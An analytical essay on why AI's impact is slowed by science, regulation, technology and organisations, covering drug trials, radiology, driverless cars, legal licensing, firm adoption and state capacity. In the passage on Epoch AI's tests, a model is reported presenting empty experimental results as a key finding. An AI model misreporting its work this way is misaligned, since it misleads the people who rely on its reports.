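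Cowen expected drug approval to become the constraint if AI multiplied the number of good ideas. The FDA's final decision is a small part of the problem. The agency's review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, when Congress let it charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. About 90% of applications pass, according to Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024). If AI produced ten times as many drug candidates, the backlog would form in clinical trials, which need patients, clinics and money. But the FDA also shapes those trials, because it decides what evidence to accept.

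### Are AI-designed drugs better?

AI-discovered drugs seem to pass Phase I more often than other drugs. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found success rates of 80 to 90% for molecules from companies built around AI. The data company IQVIA (2026) found 75% for AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies over the latest three years. Since Phase I mostly tests whether people tolerate a drug, AI is probably good at designing molecules that people tolerate. But companies that use AI may also have picked well-understood targets, which would make their drugs look safer.

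In Phase II, which tests whether a drug works, the 2024 analysis found a success rate of about 40%, comparable to past averages. The sample was small.

The FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug by the autumn of 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that beat an approved rival in a Phase III trial in June. The agency should decide on it in early 2027. However, IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* notes that the drug's designers relied on physics-based simulation and chose a target that others had already validated. It is therefore hard to call the drug a success for AI.

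Insilico's lung drug, rentosertib, has a better claim to the label. In a small Phase II trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20, as IntuitionLabs reports. The company has registered a larger trial with 320 patients. On the other side, a drug for the nerve disease ALS from Verge Genomics failed in an early trial, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

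*AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) explains why progress has been so uneven. AI improves quickly where it gets fast, cheap and accurate feedback, as it does when predicting whether a molecule will bind to a protein. Databases already hold more than a million molecules known to act on some target, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market. Knowing which targets matter in a disease is harder. Shaywitz also co-wrote the paper led by Bender, and repeats its conclusion that evidence of AI's clinical impact is "disappointingly limited".

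Low success rates in Phase II trials are mainly a scientific problem, so no change in the law would fix them. A better AI model might, so the limit is partly technical. But some of the missing data can come only from experiments on people, which take time however good the model is. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade. Much of that money has gone into speeding up the creation of molecules, which was not the slowest step.

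### Would better drugs make for shorter trials?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it does more good than harm. Amodei expects powerful AI to produce drugs with much larger effects, and guesses that each could then go from start to finish in about a year.

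The statistics support part of this. Suppose a share p₁ of untreated patients have a bad outcome, such as a stroke, and a share p₂ of treated patients do. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, each group needs roughly

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. The difference is squared, so a drug with a large effect needs far fewer of them. The table takes a disease in which 20% of untreated patients have the bad outcome within two years, spread evenly over that time.

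| What the drug does | Follow-up | Bad outcomes, untreated and treated | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents a tenth of bad outcomes | 2 years | 20% and 18% | 12,000 |
| Prevents half | 2 years | 20% and 10% | 400 |
| Prevents half | 6 months | 5% and 2.5% | 1,800 |

A company with a powerful drug could therefore recruit 1,800 patients instead of 400 and finish the follow-up 18 months sooner.

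A small or short trial can miss rare side effects and long-term results, though. In the trial of 400, about 200 people take the drug. If it causes liver failure in one patient in 200, there is a 37% chance that none of them will have it. A six-month trial also can't show whether the benefit lasts for two years. So regulators would probably want more patients and more time than the formula requires, even for an excellent drug.

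In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, objects to a similar claim that Amodei made in a podcast interview. She argues that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is osteoporosis, which makes bones brittle. Rat studies predict unusually well whether an osteoporosis drug will work, and 84% of Phase III trials succeed. Yet these trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because fractures are rare even among people at high risk. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development.

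This is strong evidence that reliable predictions don't shorten trials, but weaker evidence against the essay, whose argument depends on drugs having larger effects. An osteoporosis drug that prevented nearly all fractures would need a smaller trial than one that prevented a few more than existing drugs do. But where a good treatment exists, a new drug has less room to improve, and a fracture that would happen in year four can't be observed in year one.

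Amodei's guess is therefore most plausible for infections and fast-growing cancers, where outcomes appear early, and least plausible for dementia, osteoporosis and ageing. This matters for his larger forecast that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which allows for a few rounds of trial and error in people. Three one-year rounds would fit into that period, but at today's pace even one round would barely finish.

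Researchers can avoid some of the waiting by using a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about. For osteoporosis, the obvious one is bone density, which changes sooner than the number of fractures. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get it accepted. The data were scattered among companies, which had little reason to pay for a measure their rivals could also use. AI could help find such measures, but making this one usable required an agreement among many parties.

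Accepting indirect evidence for a treatment too easily can kill people. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the assumption that this would prevent deaths. When researchers ran a large trial, patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo.

### Waiting for paperwork

Biology accounts for only part of the time that drug trials take. The FDA's guide for patients lists several months for a Phase I trial and up to two years for a Phase II trial, but the two phases together last almost six years on average. Companies sometimes have good scientific reasons to run several trials in a phase. They also spend a lot of time between trials and recruiting patients, which IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) lists among the main factors that slow development.

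HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a US health department plan for faster trials, describes the delays before a first human trial. Companies often request a meeting with the FDA before they apply, and on average they file the application 380 days after the request. The agency then has 30 days to object, much as in China and Australia. Ethics boards must then approve the trial and hospitals must agree contracts and budgets, which can add up to 13 months before the first patient enrols.

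In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials and the regulator only needs to be notified, so a trial can start within 70 days of the final protocol. A Phase I trial that may take two years in the United States takes nine months in China, according to FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026). Both documents argue for reform and tend to quote the worst American figures, but Teslo's industry contacts also told her that Australian trials start about twice as fast as American ones.

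Some of this delay is not institutional. A hospital that takes five months to agree a budget could reorganise its own legal office. Companies also run months of unnecessary tests before Phase I because they aren't sure what the FDA requires. In June 2026 the agency published clearer requirements, which took no change in the law and no better technology. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) projects that they will save 6 to 12 months.

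The FDA has several other changes under way:

- A pilot scheme pairs companies with research institutions that help them prepare applications, and the agency reviews each part as it arrives. FDA (2026) took applications until 30 October.
- Draft guidance explains when one good trial with supporting evidence can be enough for approval, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Operation Trailblazer Launches to Restore U.S. Leadership to Clinical Trials*. Companies often run their two Phase III trials side by side, so this may save more money than time.
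- A possible future rule would require trials that run at several hospitals to rely on a single ethics board, as described in Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer FDA Moves to Accelerate and Modernize Clinical Development* (2026).

If the reforms saved the full 12 months of preparation and 13 months of ethics review and contracts, a 15-year path would shrink to just under 13 years. That would make it 1.16 times as fast, about the same speed-up as instant discovery would achieve on a 12-year path. These changes are all too recent to show up in the figures.

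AI can help with some of this work by drafting applications and matching patients to trials. OpenAI cites an estimate that such tools could shorten trials by more than 20%. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor, told Primack and Rychlewski he fears that AI will mostly speed up statistics and medical writing, while companies will still have to negotiate with hundreds of clinics and enrol patients at each.

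Abolishing the contract delays would do patients almost no harm, since a hospital's budget negotiations protect the hospital, but abolishing the trials would harm them a great deal. Only about 15% of the drugs that pass Phase I win approval. If companies could sell drugs right after Phase I, roughly six out of seven would be drugs that today fail later or that their makers abandon, usually because they don't work well enough or do harm. Doctors would have no reliable way to tell which drugs would have won approval. Early safety reviews also matter. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London suffered organ failure within hours of taking an antibody that had seemed safe in monkeys, in a trial that British regulators had reviewed beforehand.

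### Why are there still so many radiologists?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. Yet American hospitals were short of radiologists. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in diagnostic radiology that year, and average pay had risen 48% since 2015, to about $520,000, as Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress.

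In a 2024 survey by the European Society of Radiology, 48% of respondents used AI tools, up from 20% in 2018. But most of these tools do one narrow task, such as spotting a brain bleed. Reading images also took up only 36% of radiologists' time in a study of Canadian hospitals, and much of the rest went to talking with other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Even if AI made reading instant, those radiologists would be only 1.56 times as productive.

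Rules and insurance payments keep doctors involved. The FDA has cleared most of these tools as aids to a physician, and US law requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. Insurers generally pay for the doctor's reading and nothing extra for the software. But Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying hospitals up to $1,040 a case in 2020 for a program that detects strokes, and it also pays for software that analyses scans of the heart's arteries.

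If a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient usually sues the radiologist or the hospital, whatever the software indicated. But liability can move to the developer. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system that screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images, and its maker carries malpractice insurance for it.

These rules can require a lot of work that AI could make unnecessary. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In a large trial there, AI decided which scans needed a second reader. The number of readings fell by 44%, and the doctors found more cancers.

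An earlier generation of medical software shows the risk of paying for tools too soon. In 1998 the FDA approved a program that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, and Medicare soon began paying extra for its use. Within about a decade most American clinics had adopted such programs, at a cost of about $400 million a year. A study of more than 600,000 mammograms then found that the programs had not made diagnosis more accurate. Today's models are far better, but a hospital still can't tell from marketing materials whether a tool will work on its own patients and scanners.

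### Driverless cars were mostly late for technical reasons

In 2015, a Google self-driving car took a blind man along public roads in Austin with nobody else in the car. In 2025, Google's sister company Waymo provided about 14 million trips, mainly in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In China, Baidu was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week by late 2025.

American states make their own rules on driverless cars, so we can compare states that set few conditions with states that set many. Arizona's governor invited companies to test driverless cars in 2015, but Waymo did not open a fully driverless service to the public until October 2020, and only in some suburbs of Phoenix. Texas legalised driverless cars in 2017 and stopped its cities from banning them, but Waymo's public service in Austin did not begin until 2025. Waymo was not waiting for permission in either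 state. It had to make its cars able to deal with roadworks, emergency vehicles and other drivers' mistakes, and make the service cheap enough to expand.

Permission took longer in California. Regulators didn't let Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco until August 2023, after months of objections from the city's fire department and transport agency. Even so, paid driverless rides began there earlier than in Austin, where the rules were more permissive. Technical limits therefore account for at least five of the ten years of delay after 2015 in every city, and probably more in most.

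Since then the law has become the main obstacle to driverless cars in some places. At the start of 2026 New York still required a person behind the wheel, and Washington, DC, allowed tests only with a human driver on board. A separate federal rule caps exemptions for vehicles without standard equipment, such as a steering wheel, at 2,500 a year per manufacturer. The cap hardly affects Waymo, which adapts ordinary cars, but it matters to companies that want to build cars without a driver's seat.

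The safety evidence for Waymo's driverless cars is good. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. A study with the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. Waymo was involved in both studies, but the crash reports are public, and modest errors in the comparison could not explain differences this large. There are too few miles to compare deaths. American drivers cause about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles even with human drivers.

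Those results come from one company that expanded slowly. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had withheld details of the crash. If Cruise hadn't needed permits, the state would have had to go to court to stop the cars, which would have kept driving in the meantime. The permits protect pedestrians, who never agreed to take part in a test.

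Banning driverless cars with a good safety record also puts lives at risk, since about 40,000 people die on American roads each year. New York's rule accounts for few of those deaths for now, because Waymo had roughly 2,500 cars at the end of 2025, in a country with nearly 300 million vehicles. Building and paying for a large driverless fleet will take far longer than changing the law.

### Who may give legal advice?

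Every American state forbids unlicensed people to practise law, which usually includes advising someone on a particular case for money. Most states also bar anyone but lawyers from owning a law firm. A software company therefore can't simply sell AI legal advice, or buy a firm and have a few lawyers supervise the AI. Lawyers can use AI without permission, as long as they check its work and protect their clients' secrets. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented, and judges elsewhere have since punished many others.

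The rules matter most to people who can't afford a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Many of them can now ask a chatbot about an eviction notice, but it can't represent them in court, and nobody has to compensate them if its advice is wrong.

Some places have relaxed the rules. In 2020 Utah began letting companies try out new kinds of legal service under supervision, including some in which software or people without a law degree give advice. Arizona abolished its ban on outside ownership of law firms in 2021 and licensed one owned by the accounting company KPMG in 2025. England reserves only a few tasks for lawyers, such as conducting a lawsuit, and lets anyone give general legal advice. In 2025 its solicitors' regulator authorised Garfield.Law,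 a firm that uses AI to recover small debts. Named solicitors remain responsible for what the system does.

The licensing rule is not the only obstacle to cheap legal help. England does not have the rule, yet many people there also face legal problems alone, because courts are slow and complicated and a mistake can be expensive. Until recently, software could not handle such cases reliably either, so the rule may matter more now that AI is far more capable.

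Licensing partly protects clients from bad advice they can't recognise. In American immigrant communities, unlicensed "notarios" have long charged people for hopeless applications, some of which led to deportation. A lawyer who did this could lose their licence and would usually have insurance to pay the victim. AI providers could carry insurance too, as the maker of the eye-screening system does. Repealing the rule without a replacement such as insurance would make advice cheaper but leave clients to bear the harm from errors. Keeping the rule leaves most poor clients with no adviser.

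| Field | Present main limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Scientific ignorance about disease and the time needed to follow patients, with institutional delays on top | AI-designed drugs do better in Phase I but not clearly in Phase II; ethics review and contracts add up to 13 months |
| Radiology | Institutional and organisational: a doctor must sign, and reading images is only part of the job | Over 1,200 authorised AI devices by 2025, alongside record demand for radiologists |
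| Driverless cars | Technical until about 2020 or later; now the cost of expansion, and the law in some cities | Arizona allowed tests in 2015 but had no public driverless service until 2020; New York still required a driver in early 2026 |
| Law | Institutional for selling advice and appearing in court, but not for lawyers' own use of AI | Bans on unlicensed practice in every US state; looser rules in Utah, Arizona and England |

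## Is slow uptake in firms caused by the firms or by the models?

Most office work, unlike radiology or legal advice, needs no licence. An insurance company can already have AI sort its letters or draft its advertisements, as long as it obeys privacy law and accepts liability for mistakes. If offices are slow to use AI, either the models aren't good enough yet or the firms haven't rearranged their work around them.

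### How many firms use AI?

Estimates of the share of firms using AI run from a quarter to more than two thirds, mainly because surveys ask different people different questions. The largest survey, run by the US Census Bureau, contacts 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives recent results from that survey. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) instead counts firms that pay for AI, apparently using data from Ramp, a corporate card company. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveys executives. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) covers employees, and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* covers AI's effect on profits.

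| Source | Who answered | What counted as a yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses with employees | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% in early October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025 |
| St. Louis Fed | Payment records, not a survey | Paid for an AI product or service | More than half in September 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
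| Gallup | US employees | Uses AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% in the third quarter of 2026 (16% use it daily) |
| McKinsey | Companies | AI has had any effect on operating profit | 37%, with no recent growth |

Small firms lower the Census figure for AI use. In the surveys up to October 2026, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, a summary of a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when firms are weighted by their number of employees.

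The Census Bureau also changed its survey question in November 2025. Until then it had asked only whether firms used AI to produce goods and services, and 10% said yes. When it asked about AI use in any business function, the figure rose to over 17% within weeks, though firms' use of AI had hardly changed.

Regular use is much rarer than occasional use. Gallup's 53% includes people who open a chatbot three times a year. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

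Few large firms have gone much further. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyse what America's largest listed companies wrote about AI in their annual reports, where the law forbids them to mislead investors. In 2025, 11% of the companies had built AI deeply into their business, and another 10% were using it in production and expected financial results. Together, the two groups made up 5% of companies in 2022. About 62% of technology companies were in one of the two groups in 2025, which implies that about one in seven of the other companies were. This method would underrate companies that use AI but tell investors little about it.

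Consumers have taken up AI faster than firms have. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and 1.2 billion by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. But a consumer can start with a free account and ignore a bad answer, while a firm has to fit AI into work that other people depend on.

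The revenue of AI companies suggests that some firms are now using AI very heavily. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. A survey that counts the firms using AI doesn't measure this, because a company that raises its spending from $20 to $20 million a month counts as one firm either way.

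### Can AI do Epoch AI's work?

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested the technical explanation by giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, had its own workspace and Google account, and got one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

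Epoch AI graded the models' work against the requirements it sets for its own staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round of tests in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

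The models did well at coding and data analysis but poorly where they needed judgement. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty results as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still drew a cluttered chart. In the November round, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better human work.

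The choice of tasks makes the models look somewhat worse, because removing tasks they can do leaves mostly tasks they fail. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-drawing task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and staff now partly automate it.

Work that falls short of the standard can still save time. Suppose a report takes an analyst ten hours, and AI writes a draft that takes two hours to check and three and a half to fix. The firm saves four and a half hours. If the mistakes are so well hidden that checking takes eight hours instead of two, the same fixes leave the firm an hour and a half worse off. GPT-6 Astra's experiment was the second kind of failure, because someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it.

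Other tests have produced lower scores, partly because they used earlier models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The best system passed on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and less than a year later Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it built was crude and misshapen.

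The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes simulated office projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of emails, messages and files. Fable 5 met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. In April, Fortune (2026) reported on an MIT study of workplace tasks, which found that models often did passable work but rarely good work.

These results may soon be out of date. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged the new model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He found that its weaknesses were no longer simple errors and were harder to describe. For a firm, that could mean fewer mistakes that each take longer to find.

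### Why do long tasks go wrong?

Small errors add up over a long task, as in the earlier example of an AI agent with a hundred-step job. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how well models cope with long tasks by a quantity called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a given probability. METR (2026) calculates the horizon for a success rate p as

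h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the horizon at 50% and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

According to LessWrong user tdko, METR measured time horizons for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two horizons imply a β of about 0.8, which we can use to calculate the other rows below. The last column is for an imaginary model with horizons ten times as long.

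| Success rate the firm needs | Longest task for GPT-5 | Longest task for the imaginary model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 23 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | About 4 hours |
| 95% | About 4 minutes | About 37 minutes |
| 99% | About 30 seconds | About 5 minutes |

The bottom rows extrapolate well beyond the data, so they are rough. But they show how a model that sometimes completes a whole day's work might still be safe to leave alone for only a few minutes.

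Firms can avoid some of this delay by adding checks. If an automatic test catches nine out of ten errors at each step and the agent corrects them, its chance of finishing the hundred-step job with no errors left rises from 37% to 90%, using the same model. A better model would also end the delay, so the limit is partly technical and partly organisational.

Checks don't help when a model lacks a skill altogether. On the Remote Labor Index, models were no less successful on projects that had taken professionals longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music. METR's approach of rating tasks by how long they take people works well for programming, but it seems a poor guide to office work in general.

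### What would firms have to change?

Suppose a company asks an AI to write to a customer whose contract is about to expire. The AI needs the contract, the recent complaints and the reason the customer got a discount last year. The contract and complaints may be in separate computer systems, and only one salesperson may know the reason for the discount, so even a better model would lack this information unless someone provided it.

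Appel and colleagues studied how companies connect Claude to their own software, and concluded that some firms may need expensive work on their data before they can use AI for complex tasks. But they found that price mattered little, and that the most common uses tended to be the more expensive ones. This suggests that companies choose tasks mainly by what the model can do and how valuable the result is, which fits the technical explanation better.

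Redesigning workflows seems to matter too. In McKinsey's early 2025 survey, companies that had done this were more likely to report that generative AI had affected their profits. The link was the strongest among the 25 practices McKinsey compared, but only about a fifth of the companies using generative AI had redesigned any workflows. McKinsey has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells advice on reorganising companies. The link may also exist simply because well-run companies are better at both reorganising and choosing software.

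Employers can also encourage or train their staff. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations that AI could affect, for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). About 47% of workers whose employers did not encourage AI chatbots had used them at work, compared with 83% of those whose employers did. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Makridis that found employees use AI more often when they clearly understand their employer's plans for it.

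The incentives of managers and employees are harder to study. A department head whose status depends on having forty staff gains little from showing that thirty could do the work. An employee who finishes early by using AI may keep quiet about it, expecting only to be given more work.

If reorganisation is the main obstacle, profits should dip before they rise, as in the J-curve. Yu and colleagues found this pattern in profit margins as firms moved from no AI to deep use, but they found no link between AI and revenue per employee, and they do not claim that AI caused the change in profits. An earlier study of American manufacturers by Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that productivity usually fell at first after a firm adopted AI, and fell most at older firms. The manufacturers mostly used older kinds of AI, such as systems that predict when a machine will break down.

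### Programmers and call centre agents

Programmers have taken up AI unusually quickly. Coding accounted for 36% of the conversations with Claude that Appel and colleagues sampled in August 2025, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Programmers already have automatic tests that catch many errors within seconds. Most of the information the AI needs is in the code itself, and a programmer can usually undo a bad change. Technical and organisational barriers are both low in software, so we can't infer from its rapid uptake which kind matters more elsewhere.

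Even in programming, the early gains were uneven. In experiments with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, those with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks. METR ran a smaller trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew very well. The programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The models have improved greatly since then, but the trial is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

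Call centres also seem well suited to AI, since they record conversations and measure how fast agents work. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents who gave technical support by text chat. Their employer gradually introduced an AI system that suggested replies. Agents with the system solved 15% more problems per hour. The least experienced agents improved most, and the best agents hardly improved at all.

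The system used a model from the GPT-3 family, which is far weaker than today's models. If that system could raise output by 15%, a call centre that still has nothing similar is probably not waiting for better models. This is some of the best evidence for the organisational explanation, though results from one company's chat support may not carry over to phone calls from customers angry about a bill.

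Replacing customer service agents is harder than helping them. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 people. The next year its chief executive acknowledged that quality had suffered, and Klarna started hiring people for customer service again. An assistant that works without supervision also needs permission to change accounts and issue refunds, so its mistakes do more harm than a bad suggestion that an agent can ignore.

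Call centre employment has fallen only slightly. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that the number of jobs worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. If every agent had become 15% more productive and the number of enquiries had stayed the same, call centres would need 13% fewer people. Either many agents still lack AI tools or demand has grown. In the Philippines, contact centres and similar outsourcing firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association.

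### Has AI changed jobs and pay?

In a Census question last winter, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their total number of staff over the previous six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers were almost the same two years earlier, although far fewer firms used AI then.

Humlum and Vestergaard linked their Danish survey to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time on average, but had no measurable effect on pay or hours in any of the 11 occupations studied. The data ruled out average effects larger than 1%, but covered only the first two years after ChatGPT appeared, when models were much less capable.

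*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found a larger effect on young workers in American payroll records. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline. Higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the fall, though it remained after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms.

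The three results are compatible. A firm that hires two graduates instead of three, and keeps its existing staff, may well report that AI has not changed its employment. Young programmers and customer service agents are a small share of all workers, so even a sharp fall in their hiring would barely affect total national employment.

### Telling the two explanations apart

The Census figures show no obvious jump in AI use after major model releases, as there should be if the models are the main limit. The share of businesses using AI rose by about seven percentage points in eleven months, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold over a similar period. However, firms slightly exceeded their own expectations. Yu and colleagues report that in late April 2026, 19.8% of firms used AI and 23.0% expected to be using it within six months. By early October, 24.6% were using it.

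But a count of firms mostly measures when they start using AI, and even a mediocre model might be enough to get them started. Measures of how much they use it have moved more sharply. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026, then by 47% in the third. New features can also change behaviour quickly. Appel and colleagues found that after Claude gained web search in March 2025, the share of conversations that involved searching databases and other sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49%. The share in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39% in eight months, though some users may just have become more confident.

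If organisations are the main limit, new firms built around AI should outgrow old ones, because they have no established procedures to change. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more, which fits this prediction but doesn't show that they grow faster as a result. Some AI start-ups have grown very fast, but many of them sell AI tools, so their growth mainly reflects demand for AI. An accounting firm or insurance broker that used AI to take customers from established rivals would be a better test. So far there are only scattered examples, which counts somewhat against a purely organisational explanation, though such firms need time to win customers' trust.

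The cause seems to depend on how AI is used. Today's models are often good enough to help a person who checks their work, and firms are slow to adopt this use because of their data, staff training and habits. For whole jobs done unsupervised, Epoch AI's results suggest that the models are still the main limit. Better models will remove that limit for more work, perhaps quickly, but firms will still have to reorganise before they gain much.

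Whether firms or models are the cause of slow uptake, AI use is currently too light to have much effect on national productivity. If the 16% of American employees who use AI daily each saved 5% of their working time and spent it on equally productive work, output per hour would rise by about 0.8%. Over three years, that would add less than 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which has recently varied by more than that from one year to the next in the United States.

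## Can AI make governments better at getting things done?

The manager of a firm can order staff to use AI, but a government that wants to lay a water main needs money from its finance ministry, consent from the people it will inconvenience, and staff who can run the project. State capacity depends on all three.

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (October 2025), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama recalls a talk by an AI engineer who expected advanced AI to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay higher bills for one. Unionised workers at the water authority fear losing their jobs to automation, business owners don't want their streets torn up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed gangs also buy water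 where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices.

Fukuyama's March 2026 essay "What AI Hypists Miss", summarised in You On AI Field Guide's *The Three Circles of Policy*, divides policy into identifying a problem, finding the best solution and carrying it out. Fukuyama thinks intelligence helps little with this last step, because a language model can't interact with the people affected, message them or come up with resources.

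### Could an AI win people over?

Part of that reason is out of date. An AI agent with an email account can write to every household along the route of a new pipe and answer the replies. It may also be convincing. In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, AI systems were better than people at persuading others by text, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quoted in Restructured News' *Believe Me*. But persuasion works best on people who are undecided or mistaken. The water gang knows how much it would lose, and the union can also use AI to persuade residents.

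Bargaining might help more. Suppose piped water would leave residents $70 million a year better off after paying for the system, and would cost the illegal sellers and redundant workers $20 million a year. The city could fully compensate everyone who lost money and still gain $50 million a year. AI could estimate each group's loss and draft the offers. But the workers have to believe the next mayor will keep paying them, and the illegal sellers have to believe the police will act if they refuse. American dockworkers accepted shipping containers in return for guaranteed wages partly because their union could enforce a contract.

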